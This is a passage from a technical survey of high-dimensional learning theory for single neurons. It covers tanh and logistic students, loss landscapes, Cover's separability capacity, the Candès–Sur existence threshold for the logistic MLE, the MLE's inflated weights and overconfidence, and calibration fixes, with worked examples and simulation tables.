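In *Dynamics of Training* (1996), Bos and Opper calculated the training path exactly rather than approximately, but only for a linear student, with the teacher still a tanh unit. They averaged over teachers with random directions instead of over training samples, which avoids the replica method. Along an eigenvector of the input covariance with eigenvalue μ, t gradient steps of size η multiply the weight error by (1 − ημ)ᵗ, whereas continuous training multiplies it by e^(−μt). Integrals over the linear unit's eigenvalue density then give the training and test errors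 at every step. With 200 inputs, α = 1.5 and R = 5, simulations followed the calculated curves closely.

To a linear student, a tanh teacher looks like a linear teacher of norm H(R) plus a residual of variance G − H², where G = E[tanh²(Ru)]. At R = 5 the signal has variance 0.62 and the residual 0.23. For α > 1 a fully trained student has the error

½ (G − H²) · α/(α − 1),

which diverges at α = 1 and falls towards 0.11 with unlimited data. This is the linear unit's familiar peak, with the teacher's curvature in the role of noise. A tanh student of the same teacher has zero error in this whole range.

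The step-by-step theory adds several practical results:

- The learning rate must stay below 2/(1 + √α)², which is twice the inverse of the largest eigenvalue.
- Early stopping largely avoids the slow convergence near α = 1, where the number of steps rises only slightly.
- For large α, two steps over the whole training set are enough to reach the best convergence rate, an excess of ½(G − H²)/α over the final error.

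The last result follows from the eigenvalues. For large α they all lie close to α, with a relative spread of order 1/√α. A step whose size is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue therefore multiplies the squared weight error by a factor of order 1/α, and a second step does the same. After one step the excess already falls as 1/α, but at R = 5 its constant is about fifteen times too large.

Bos and Opper left weight decay to a longer paper, but the theory of the linear unit already gives the best penalty, the noise-to-signal ratio (G − H²)/H². At R = 5 this ratio is 0.37 for every α, and as R grows it approaches 0.57, its value for threshold labels.

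### Squared error on a sigmoid unit is not convex

Bos's curves are based on the assumption that training reaches zero error. This is safe for a linear unit, because its squared error is convex and so every local minimum is global. For a tanh unit, the loss on a single example flattens out when the weighted sum is large and has the wrong sign, and a sum of such losses can have several minima.

A unit with a single weight can have two local minima with only two examples. With inputs 10 and 1 and targets 0.9 and −0.9, the summed squared error has one minimum near w = 0.09, where it is 1.0, and another near w = −1.5, where it is 3.6. If each of d weights has its own pair of such examples, with all other inputs zero, the total loss is a sum of d separate functions and has 2^d local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the number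 can grow exponentially with the dimension.

These examples contradict each other, however, and a graded teacher's examples never do. Consider how the loss changes as the student moves directly away from the teacher, in the direction w − w∗. Up to a positive constant, each example contributes

(tanh bᵢ − tanh aᵢ) · tanh′(bᵢ) · (bᵢ − aᵢ).

The first and last factors always have the same sign and the slope of tanh is positive, so no contribution is negative. At a stationary point the sum is zero, so bᵢ = aᵢ on every example. Every stationary point in Bos's model therefore has zero training error, at any α and any R. Training can still be slow, because the slope of tanh at a weighted sum of 5 is about 0.0002, so a student's weights hardly change when they are large and wrong.

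This argument fails with label noise, because a single noisy example can push the student away from the teacher. With enough examples, the noise averages out. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) proves this for a sigmoid unit fit to 0/1 labels by squared error. On unlimited data the label's average is σ(a), so the sign argument shows that the teacher is the only stationary point. The paper then shows that the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives on n examples differ from their unlimited-data versions by at most a constant times √(d log n/n), for all weights in a ball at once. When this difference is small enough, the loss on n examples also has only one minimum.

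The theorem requires n ≥ C d log d, weights within a ball, and a teacher norm of at most a third of the ball's radius. Under these conditions, the ball contains a single local minimum, at a distance of order √(d log n/n) from the teacher. Gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on neither n nor d. The constants depend on the ball's radius, and therefore on the largest teacher norm allowed.

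### Noisy examples at a fixed sample ratio

Because of the factor log d, the condition eventually fails at every α in the proportional limit, where n/d stays fixed while log d grows. The theorem also bounds the error rather than giving its value. Since 2025, several papers have closed much of this gap.

The replica method had long predicted the answer. Write ℓ(v) = ½(tanh v − y)² for the loss of one example at weighted sum v, and let b be the student's weighted sum on a new input, as before. On a training input the fit has pulled the sum towards the target, from b to the value v that minimises (v − b)²/(2τ) + ℓ(v). Without a ridge penalty, three equations determine r, Q and the strength of the pull τ:

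E[ τℓ″(v) / (1 + τℓ″(v)) ] = 1/α, E[ ℓ′(v) v ] = 0, E[ ℓ′(v) a ] = 0.

We can check these equations on the linear unit, for which ℓ″ = 1. The first equation then gives τ = 1/(α − 1), and the other two give an error of s²/(α − 1), which matches the result from random matrix theory for outputs with noise variance s².

Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved such formulas for non-convex losses. An inequality for Gaussian processes shows that no student's training loss can be lower than the replica value. An iterative algorithm, approximate message passing, then reaches that value, provided that

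E[ ( τℓ″(v) / (1 + τℓ″(v)) )² ] < 1/α.

Physicists call this the replicon condition, and the replica-symmetric formulas are wrong when it fails. The algorithm in the proof starts from a vector built from the teacher's weights, so the theorem locates the global minimum but doesn't show that a student could find it.

The theorem also needs either a ridge penalty with a loss that grows without limit, or a cap on the student norm. Squared error stays bounded for a tanh unit as the weights grow, so a tanh unit trained on squared error needs the cap. A bounded loss also limits the damage any single wrong example can do. In the main worked example, regression with outliers, Tukey's bounded loss reached a lower estimation error than the convex Huber loss, which keeps growing with the size of the residual.

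Mathematicians count other local minima with the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where the gradient of a random function vanishes. The formula integrates, over all weight vectors, the probability density of a zero gradient times the average absolute determinant of the matrix of second derivatives there. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) adapts the formula to training losses in the proportional limit. The expected number of minima with a given overlap and norm behaves like an exponential in n. If the exponent is negative everywhere except at one pair (r, Q), then all local minima have the same test error.

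Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, showed that this typically happens once α exceeds a constant, if the loss on unlimited data has a single minimum. That removes the log d. The surviving pair (r, Q) satisfies the same equations as the replica solution. Their smoothness conditions allow a tanh unit whose teacher's outputs carry bounded noise, but exclude ±1 labels, because such a label jumps as the teacher's weighted sum changes.

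Their test case is again regression with Tukey's loss. They ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets with d = 200. Above a certain α, all runs ended at the same weights, and below it they ended far apart. The formulas remained accurate at smaller α than the theorem covers, so the proved constant is larger than necessary.

A single minimum is sufficient for successful training, but not necessary. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, counted minima for phase retrieval, where the student sees only the size of the teacher's weighted sum and not its sign. Their calculation meets the standard of rigour in theoretical physics but is not a full proof. At d = 512, gradient descent already succeeded at values of α where their upper bound still allows exponentially many local minima. By their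 account, the typical minimum at those values no longer traps gradient descent, because it has developed a downhill direction towards the teacher.

Phase retrieval is harder than fitting a tanh unit in one respect, because the average gradient gives no direction towards the teacher when the student has zero overlap with it, whereas a tanh student's average gradient points towards the teacher from the first step. Neither of the two 2026 papers calculates the α at which the last bad minimum disappears for a noisy tanh unit.

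## When the logistic fit exists: the separability threshold, 1965 to 2020

The logistic loss is convex in the weights, so a logistic student cannot get stuck in a poor minimum the way a tanh student can. However, the loss may have no minimum. For random inputs and large n and d, α and R alone determine with near certainty whether a minimum exists.

### Why a separable sample has no finite fit

A sample is separable if some hyperplane classifies every example correctly. The logistic loss then keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) does not exist. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024) explain in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* that this means at least one component of the MLE is infinite. An iterative optimiser will still return finite weights, but their size depends on when it stops.

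In the opposite case, the sample overlaps, which means that every nonzero weight vector puts at least one example on the wrong side of its hyperplane. Moving far in any direction then makes some example's loss grow without limit, so the total loss has a minimum at a finite weight vector. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that the MLE exists exactly when the sample overlaps. So it also doesn't exist in the borderline case, where some hyperplane has no example on the wrong side but has some examples exactly on it. With Gaussian inputs, this case has probability zero.

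The same condition holds for the probit teacher and for any other label model in which the logarithms of both label probabilities are concave functions of the weighted sum (Tang and Ye, 2019, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*).

A linear program can check whether a given sample overlaps. It maximises Σ yᵢ w·xᵢ while keeping every yᵢ w·xᵢ at zero or above and every weight between −1 and 1, and the sample overlaps if w = 0 is the only solution. The test requires the sample, so it can't be used to decide in advance how many examples to collect.

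### Labels unrelated to the inputs

Thomas Cover answered that question for labels that are independent of the inputs. His best-known account is a 1965 paper, but the argument already appears in a technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964). The argument assumes only that any d of the n inputs are linearly independent, which holds with probability one for Gaussian inputs. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label the inputs, Cover counted the number C(n, d) that a hyperplane through the origin can produce.

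Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one input at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first n inputs. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new input, a slight tilt in either direction gives the new input either label, and the old labelling has two separable extensions. Otherwise it has only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) of the labellings have two extensions. Hence

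C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1),

and the solution is

C(n, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀^(d−1) binom(n − 1, k).

For three points in the plane, this gives 6 of the 8 labellings. In the other two, the three points surround the origin once the inputs labelled −1 are flipped through it.

If the labels are fair coin flips, all 2ⁿ labellings are equally likely, so the sample is separable with probability C(n, d)/2ⁿ. This equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. The expected number of heads is (n − 1)/2, so a sample is very likely to be separable when α is below 2 and very unlikely when α is above 2. At n = 2d the probability is exactly one half. Cover therefore described a threshold unit as having a capacity of two random patterns per weight, and Gardner obtained the same limit from a volume calculation more than twenty years later.

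The coin tosses also show that the change is sharp. With n = 4,000, the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 32. Nearly the whole change from separable to overlapping samples happens within two standard deviations of the mean, which corresponds to 1/α between about 0.484 and 0.516.

### The threshold for a logistic teacher

With a logistic teacher the labels do depend on the inputs, and Cover's count no longer gives the probability, because some labellings are more likely than others. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur solved this case in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*. In the proportional limit, the probability that the MLE exists goes to one if 1/α < h(R) and to zero if 1/α > h(R), where

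h(R) = min over t of E[ ((tV − Z)₊)² ].

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. V = yu is the label times the input's coordinate along the teacher, and Z is a standard normal random variable independent of V. V is positive when the label agrees with the sign of the teacher's weighted sum and negative otherwise.

The proof turns the search for a hyperplane in d dimensions into a problem about a cone in n dimensions, with one axis for each example.

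1. **Rotate the inputs.** Place the teacher's weights along the first axis. The label then depends only on the first coordinate, and the other d − 1 coordinates remain independent standard normal numbers even after multiplication by the label.

2. **Collect the examples into vectors.** Let **V** be the vector of the n values of V, and let **X**₂, …, **X**_d be the vectors of the other coordinates, each multiplied by the labels. The sample is separable if some combination b₁**V** + b₂**X**₂ + … + b_d**X**_d has no negative entry and is not zero.

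3. **Separate the random part.** The vectors **X**₂, …, **X**_d span a subspace of dimension d − 1 whose orientation is uniformly random. Apart from an event of exponentially small probability, the sample is separable exactly when this subspace meets, somewhere other than at zero, the cone of all vectors t**V** + **p** in which **p** has no negative entry.

4. **Compare dimensions.** Two randomly oriented subspaces of n-dimensional space meet away from zero if their dimensions add up to more than n. A similar rule holds for a subspace and a convex cone, once the cone has a suitable dimension.

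That dimension is the statistical dimension, the average squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone. For a subspace, it equals the ordinary dimension. For the set of vectors with no negative entry, it is n/2, because the projection sets the negative entries, on average half of them, to zero. The rule in step 4 is the approximate kinematic formula, which *Living on the edge* (2013) applies to phase transitions in many other convex problems. The formula is accurate to within order √n.

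The statistical dimension of the cone in step 3 is n minus the average squared distance from a standard normal vector **Z** to the cone. For a fixed t, the best choice of **p** removes the difference in every entry where Z exceeds tV and leaves a gap of (tV − Z)₊ in the others. The squared distance is therefore the minimum over t of Σ (tVᵢ − Zᵢ)₊², which is close to n·h(R) for large n. The subspace meets the cone when (d − 1) + n − n·h(R) exceeds n, which in the limit means 1/α > h(R).

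Tang and Ye proved that the same formula holds for other label models and for some non-Gaussian inputs.

### From 2 at small norm to 0.985 R at large norm

When R = 0, V is standard normal, so tV − Z is symmetric and half of its mean square, ½(t² + 1), comes from positive values. This is smallest at t = 0, so h(0) = 1/2, which gives Cover's threshold of α = 2. For small R, expanding around R = 0 gives h(R) ≈ 1/2 − R²/(4π), or a threshold of α ≈ 2 + R²/π. A weak teacher therefore hardly changes the number of examples needed for the logistic fit to exist.

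As R goes to infinity, V becomes |u|, which is never negative. A large negative t then makes tV − Z negative almost everywhere, so h falls to zero. This agrees with the fact that a sample from a threshold teacher is separable at every α.

The rate of this fall takes a little more work. Examples in the band that sets the noise floor, where |u| is of order 1/R, can have a negative V, and their cost then grows with t²V². Since V² is of order 1/R² there, t can be as large as order R before the cost becomes serious. So set t = −cR and s = R|u|, and write ψ(x) for E[((x − Z)₊)²], which equals (1 + x²)Φ(x) + xφ(x). With the same constant density √(2/π) as for the noise floor, the formula becomes

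R·h(R) → √(2/π) · min over c of ∫₀^∞ [ σ(s) ψ(−cs) + σ(−s) ψ(cs) ] ds.

The identity ψ(x) + ψ(−x) = 1 + x² splits the integral into three parts:

ln 2 + 1.803 c² + ∫₀^∞ tanh(s/2) ψ(−cs) ds.

The minimum is near c = 0.38, where the parts are 0.693, 0.260 and 0.319. Their sum, 1.272, times √(2/π) gives 1.015. So h(R) ≈ 1.015/R, and the threshold is

α ≈ 0.985 R.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, note that h is at most of order 1/R, and their finite-sample theorem has a threshold of the same order, n ~ Rd. Numerical minimisation of the full formula gives the following values:

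| R | Threshold α = 1/h(R) | Noise floor | Labels per dimension that contradict the teacher, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.325 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 0.222 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5.40 | 0.105 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.055 | 0.55 |

The last column is the threshold times the noise floor. At R = 10, for example, a sample just below the threshold contains about 0.55d labels that the teacher's weights get wrong, yet another hyperplane gets every label right. Chardon and colleagues make the same point for large norms. When n is much larger than R but much smaller than Rd, the teacher's weights typically do not separate the sample, but the d dimensions leave enough freedom to find nearby weights that do. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) likewise attributes separation in this range to the norm and the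 dimension together.

These numbers conflict with common advice. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* mentions the rules of thumb that classical formulas are reasonably safe with five or ten examples per dimension. But five examples per dimension are too few for the MLE to exist at R = 5, and ten are too few at R = 10. The linear growth depends, however, on labels becoming reliable away from the boundary. If a fixed fraction of labels were flipped at random, h would stay above zero however large R became.

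### Simulations and the intercept

Candès and Sur tested the formula with n = 4,000 examples, 1/α between 0 and 0.6, and R between 0 and 10. At each point of a grid they generated 50 samples and used linear programming to check which were separable. The share of samples with an MLE changed from nearly all to nearly none across the predicted curve. They also proved that, for any R, the transition occurs over a range of 1/α of width order n^(−1/2), as Cover's coin tosses already imply for R = 0.

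Most software also fits an intercept, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. An intercept in the teacher makes one label more common than the other. The formula then needs a second variable,

h = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[ ((t₀y + t₁V − Z)₊)² ].

If the teacher has no intercept, the best t₀ is zero, and fitting one anyway leaves the threshold where it was.

An unbalanced sample is easier to separate, because a student that always predicts the common label is already right most of the time. If 90% of the labels are positive and the inputs carry no information about them, the formula gives a threshold of 1/α = 0.255, so the MLE needs about 3.9 examples per dimension instead of the 2 it needs with balanced labels. In the simulations, the MLE existed in every sample when 1/α was below 0.24 and in none when 1/α was above 0.28. The teacher's intercept β₀ and norm R have much the same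 effect on the threshold. For a given value of β₀² + R², moving a quarter of the total from R² to β₀² hardly changes the curve.

### A transition in the fit, not in the best possible error

Physicists and statisticians both call this threshold a phase transition. The logistic fit stops existing there, while the lowest test error that any method can reach changes smoothly. With binary weights, that lowest error instead falls suddenly to zero at α = 1.245.

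At one end of the curve, R = 0, the MLE begins to exist at α = 2, but the labels are random, so every method has a test error of one half on both sides of that threshold. At the other end, where the teacher is a threshold unit, the MLE never exists, but the Bayes-optimal error still falls smoothly as α grows.

For norms in between, the Bayes-optimal method averages over all weight vectors, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. If the teacher's weights come from a Gaussian distribution, this average is well defined whether or not the sample is separable. The plausibility also has a single peak, because the logarithms of the label probabilities are concave. This rules out a second, distant group of plausible students, which caused the jump with binary weights.

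Penalised fits also survive the threshold. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz studied the Jeffreys penalty, which rewards weights at which the data are informative and which keeps every estimate finite as long as the inputs span all dimensions. They simulated 100 combinations of α, norm and intercept with n = 2,000, and at 78 of them the MLE does not exist in the limit. For teachers without an intercept, their empirical formula on the separable side is that the estimates are centred on the teacher's weights times

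α^1.17 / R^1.05.

The student's component along the teacher is R times this factor, or about α^1.17/R^0.05, so it barely depends on R. At α = 2 it is about 2.1 for a teacher of norm 5 and 2.0 for a teacher of norm 10. With this method, one can tell from a separable sample that the teacher's norm is large, but can learn little about how large it is. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz conjectured the formula from the simulations, and it becomes less accurate when the intercept is large compared with the norm.

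Above the threshold, three equations determine the overlap and norm of the MLE, much like those for squared error on a tanh unit. Sur and Candès had solved them numerically for various values of α above the threshold, but a solution had been proved to exist for every such α only when R = 0. Koriyama and Bellec (2025), in *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models*, proved that the equations have exactly one solution when α is above the threshold and none when α is at or below it.

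## Test error of unpenalised logistic regression, from 2018

Once α is above the existence threshold, the logistic fit (the MLE) has finite weights. Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès showed in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* that when α stays fixed as n and d grow, the MLE centres on weights that are longer than the teacher's and scatters more than the textbook formula predicts. The textbook theory keeps d fixed as n grows. In that limit, the MLE centres on the teacher's weights, and the curvature of the loss gives the size of the scatter.

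### A multiple of the teacher's weights plus noise

In the proportional limit, each fitted weight behaves like

m × (teacher's weight) + s × (standard normal noise),

and the noise is independent of the teacher's weights. The multiple m is larger than 1. Both m and s depend only on α and R, so two teachers of the same norm give the same m and s even if one has a few large weights and the other has many small ones.

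Sur and Candès give their inputs variance 1/n instead of 1, which makes every weight √n times larger than in the scaling used so far. Their s has to be read in that scale. With standard normal inputs, the noise on each weight is s/√n, and the squared length of the noise over all d weights is s²/α. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the teacher in high dimensions, so

Q² = m²R² + s²/α and r = mR/Q.

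### Three equations in three unknowns

The third unknown, τ, is the strength of the pull that also appeared in the equations for a tanh unit. Adding an input with label y to the training set moves the student's weighted sum on it from b to the value v that minimises

(v − b)²/(2τ) + ℓ(v), where ℓ(v) = log(1 + e^(−yv)).

The function that takes b to v is the proximal operator of the loss. It balances a low loss on the example against keeping v close to b. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = b − τℓ′(v). For example, at R = √5 and α = 10 the equations below give τ = 0.9605. If the student would otherwise be undecided on an input (b = 0), including that input in training with label +1 gives v ≈ 0.39 and raises the student's probability for the correct label from 50% to about 60%.

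With b = ma + (s/√α)z, where z is a standard normal number independent of a and y, the equations are

s² = α² E[ (τℓ′(v))² ],

E[ a ℓ′(v) ] = 0,

E[ 1/(1 + τℓ″(v)) ] = 1 − 1/α.

These equations are the same as those for squared error on a tanh unit, except that the loss is different. The first is equivalent, by Stein's identity, to its counterpart there, E[ℓ′(v)v] = 0. The paper writes α, σ and λ for m, s and τ.

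### Where the equations come from

A leave-one-out argument explains each equation. Suppose we remove one example, with input x, from the training set and refit. The new weights are independent of x, so the student's sum on x has the distribution of b. When we put the example back, the weights move by approximately H⁻¹x times the example's residual −ℓ′(v), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The sum on x therefore changes from b to v, a change of approximately xᵀH⁻¹x times the residual. In high dimensions, xᵀH⁻¹x is close to the trace of H⁻¹ for every example, and this trace is τ. This gives v = b − τℓ′(v), which is the proximal operator again.

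The second equation follows because the gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum. The residuals, weighted by the inputs, therefore sum to zero in every direction, including the teacher's.

The third uses the leverage of an example, which is the sensitivity of its fitted sum to a small change in its own target. The leverage equals τℓ″(v)/(1 + τℓ″(v)). The n leverages add up to d, the number of fitted weights, so their average is d/n = 1/α.

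The first equation comes from leaving out an input coordinate that the teacher's output does not depend on, then adding it back. The coordinate's fitted weight is proportional to the sum of its values times the residuals of the fit without it. The values are independent of those residuals, so the sum is normal with mean zero and variance equal to the mean squared residual. The constant of proportionality is ατ, which gives the equation for s².

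Sur and Candès made this heuristic reasoning rigorous with approximate message passing, an algorithm that alternates between weights and weighted sums. Each round updates the weights from the current residuals, recomputes the sums, and subtracts a correction that cancels the influence of each example on its own sum. With this correction, the weights after every round are a multiple of the teacher's plus Gaussian noise, and a recursion in three scalars tracks the multiple, the noise and the pull. A fixed point of the recursion solves the three equations, and a fixed point of the algorithm has zero loss gradient and is therefore the MLE. The last step of the proof shows that the algorithm approaches the MLE. As in the proof for non-convex losses, the algorithm's starting vector can't be constructed without knowing the teacher's weights.

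### A worked example at R = √5

Sur and Candès chose R = √5 ≈ 2.236 for most of their examples. About 95% of the teacher's label probabilities then lie between 0.011 and 0.989. According to the threshold formula, the MLE exists when α is above about 3.07.

At α = 5, the solution is m = 1.499 and s = 4.744, so

Q² = 1.499² · 5 + 4.744²/5 = 11.24 + 4.50 = 15.74.

This gives Q = 3.97, or 1.77 times the teacher's norm, and r = 1.499 · 2.236/3.97 = 0.845.

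At α = 10, m = 1.1678 and s = 3.3466, so

Q² = 6.82 + 1.12 = 7.94.

Here Q = 2.82, or 1.26 times the teacher's norm, and r = 0.927.

The probit approximation turns these overlaps into classification errors. The equivalent probit norm is 2.236/1.7 = 1.315, and the factor that multiplies r in the closed form is 1.315/√(1 + 1.315²) = 0.796. Hence:

- at α = 5, arccos(0.845 · 0.796)/π = 26.5%;
- at α = 10, arccos(0.927 · 0.796)/π = 23.6%;
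- for the teacher's own weights, arccos(0.796)/π = 20.7%.

Numerical averages over the logistic probabilities themselves differ from these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the data from α = 5 to α = 10 halves the excess error from 5.8 to 2.9 points.

Inserting the same R, Q and r in the formula for the logistic loss gives the last column of this table:

| α | m | r | Q | Classification error | Logistic loss |
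|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.499 | 0.845 | 3.97 | 26.5% | 0.679 |
| 10 | 1.168 | 0.927 | 2.82 | 23.6% | 0.507 |
| Unlimited data | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 20.7% | 0.435 |

With five examples per dimension, the MLE predicts nearly three quarters of new labels correctly, but its loss is barely below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of a student that assigns probability 50% to every label.

Textbook theory corresponds to m = 1 and s = 2.66. At α = 5 it predicts an overlap of 0.883 and a classification error of 25.2%, 1.3 percentage points too low. It also predicts that the loss exceeds the teacher's 0.435 by d/(2n) = 0.10, but the actual excess is 0.24.

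### Simulations and standard errors

The theory describes the limit of infinite n and d, but it is accurate at ordinary sizes. Sur and Candès plotted fitted weights against true ones for n = 4,000 examples and d = 800 inputs (α = 5). The points scattered around a line of slope 1.499, as predicted, and clearly not around one of slope 1.

They then measured the noise by drawing 10,000 data sets of the same size from a teacher that ignores half of the inputs, so the true weights of those inputs are zero. The fitted weights for those inputs had a standard deviation of about 4.75, close to the theoretical 4.744. The classical value, 1/√ν = 2.66, where ν = E[σ′(Ru)] ≈ 0.141 is the average slope of the sigmoid, is too small by a factor of 1.78. Statistical software estimates the standard error from the fitted weights, which gives a larger value, but for a typical ignored input this estimate was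 still below 4.5 in all 10,000 data sets.

Standard errors that are too small make irrelevant inputs look important. The usual likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without an input, should give an irrelevant input a p-value below 5% in 5% of data sets. In these simulations it did so in 10.8%. The distortion is much greater at the strict levels researchers use when testing many inputs at once, and p-values below 0.01% appeared 14 times too often. The correction derived from the theory is to divide the test statistic by s²/(ατ), which is 1.166 at α = 10. The corrected test gave p-values below 5% in 5.03% of data sets with n = 4,000.

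To see how quickly the limit sets in, they repeated the experiment 68,000 times at α = 10 for each of three sizes:

| n | d | Measured m | Measured s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 1.1703 | 3.3567 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 1.1687 | 3.3519 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 1.1681 | 3.3489 |
| Theory | | 1.1678 | 3.3466 |

Even with 200 inputs, both numbers are within 0.3% of the limit.

When α is large, the equations return to the textbook values, with m tending to 1 and s to 1/√ν. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, calculated the first correction to the student norm:

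Q − R ≈ 1 / ( 2αR · E[u² σ′(Ru)] ).

At R = √5 this formula gives an excess norm of 4.5/α, which is 0.45 at α = 10 and 0.90 at α = 5. The full equations give 0.58 and 1.73. The MLE's norm is therefore well above the teacher's even far from the separability threshold, and the excess grows faster than 1/α as α approaches the threshold.

### Near the threshold, the norm diverges but the angle does not

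When α falls towards 3.07, the student norm goes to infinity, since just below that value the loss has no minimum. The direction has a perfectly ordinary limit. Koriyama and Bellec proved that the minimum over t in the threshold formula is reached at a finite t, and their proof shows what this t means. At the threshold, the loss stops rising along one particular direction, in which the student's weighted sum is |t|·u plus standard normal noise. The MLE runs off to infinity in that direction, so its overlap tends to

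r = |t|/√(1 + t²).

At R = √5 the minimum is at |t| ≈ 0.87, which gives r ≈ 0.66 and a classification error of about 32.5%. This error is poor, 6 percentage points higher than at α = 5, but it does not behave unusually at this point.

The logistic loss goes to infinity. On an input whose label contradicts the student's prediction, the loss is roughly |b|, which grows in proportion to Q. Such inputs always exist because the labels are random and the student's direction is wrong. With r = 0.66, each additional unit of student norm adds about 0.19 to the average test loss. The norm has no effect on classification error. Just below α = 5, the MLE's loss rises above 0.693, the loss from predicting a probability of 1/2 for every input. From there down to the threshold, its probabilities are worse than that constant prediction, although its predicted labels are still right about two-thirds of the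 time or more.

### Overconfidence

A student that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives probability p, a fraction p have the label +1. It is overconfident if the true fraction is below p for p above one half. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, expressed the true fraction through the same three numbers R, Q and r. Among inputs on which the student's weighted sum is b, the teacher's sum is normal with mean (rR/Q)·b and standard deviation R√(1 − r²). The true fraction is therefore

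E[ σ( (rR/Q) b + R√(1 − r²) z ) ].

Two things lower it. The factor rR/Q is less than 1 when the student's weights are too long or point the wrong way. In addition, the unknown part of the teacher's sum adds spread, and because the sigmoid flattens out, spread pulls the average towards one half. In the worked example, the factor is 0.48 at α = 5 and 0.74 at α = 10, and the formula gives:

| Student's probability | True fraction at α = 5 | True fraction at α = 10 |
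|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 69% | 81% |
| 99% | 85% | 96% |

In their main theorem, Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and the examples greatly outnumber the weights. They expanded the three equations for large α and found that the student's probability p exceeds the true fraction by C/α to leading order, where C is positive for every p between 0.5 and 1. For R = √5 and p = 90%, C ≈ 0.79, so a student with 100 examples per dimension is still overconfident by about 0.8 percentage points.

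Textbook theory does not predict this effect because it holds d fixed as n grows. In that setting, the gap fluctuates around zero by an amount of order 1/√n, and the student is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. When d grows with n, the fluctuations vanish and the bias of order d/n remains. Bai and colleagues simulated students with d = 100, R = 1 and α between 4 and 100, and found overconfidence throughout, closely matching the predicted curves.

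Whether the fitted student is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the sigmoid. If α is large and the loss matches the output function, any symmetric function that is concave for positive inputs, such as the logistic function, makes the student overconfident at every p above one half. Bai and colleagues also constructed a function that is convex for small positive inputs and obtained an underconfident student, but only for p between 0.50 and 0.51. No sigmoid avoids overconfidence at every p, because a function that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere.

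Bai and colleagues got the same result with real images. They fitted a logistic model with several classes to 25,000 pictures from five categories of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per picture. The model was overconfident on the true labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, so a mismatch between model and data cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

Below the threshold, the norm of the fit diverges as the ridge penalty goes to zero. Clarté and colleagues found that the calibration gap tends to p − 0.5 in this limit. This happens because a student with very large weights gives a probability such as 75% only to inputs that lie almost exactly on its hyperplane. The side these inputs fall on is unrelated to their label, and half of them are positive.

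### Repairing the probabilities

The obvious remedy is to rescale the weights, but the factor must be smaller than 1/m. Sur and Candès divided the fitted weights by m, which centres them on the teacher's, and the predicted probabilities then scattered around the true ones instead of being pushed towards 0 and 1. This makes the student's sum right on average for a given input, but calibration depends on what the teacher's sum is likely to be given the student's. An unusually large student sum is partly noise, so the teacher's sum on such inputs tends to be smaller. At α = 5, a 90% prediction from the corrected weights still comes true only 78% of the time.

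Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, built the correction from the angle between student and teacher. Their predictor replaces the part of the teacher's weighted sum that the student's sum does not determine with random noise and averages the sigmoid over it, exactly as in the formula for the true fraction. The worse the alignment, the more noise it adds and the closer its predictions move to one half. They proved that this predictor is calibrated in the proportional limit, and that no other function of the student's weighted sum comes closer to the true probabilities under squared error or any other measure in a wide family that includes the logistic loss. The predictor requires the angle, which can be estimated from the training data.

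Practitioners more often use Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the student's weighted sums on held-out examples. For a probit teacher, Li and Sur showed that Platt scaling converges to their predictor as the held-out set grows, and a logistic teacher is close enough to a probit one for the result to carry over approximately. The limiting slope is

(rR/Q) / √( 1 + (R/1.7)²(1 − r²) ),

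which is 0.39 in the worked example at α = 5. Multiplying the weights by this number shortens the student to a norm of about 1.5, less than the teacher's 2.24, and lowers its test loss from 0.68 to 0.52. Every predicted label, and hence the classification error of 26.5%, stays the same.

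## Ridge penalty, maximum margin and the Bayes-optimal error, 2019 to 2026

A ridge penalty changes both the direction and the norm of the student, whereas Platt scaling changes only the norm. The ridge penalty also gives a finite fit below the separability threshold.

### A finite fit at every sample ratio

The penalised student minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + ½ λ d |w|²,

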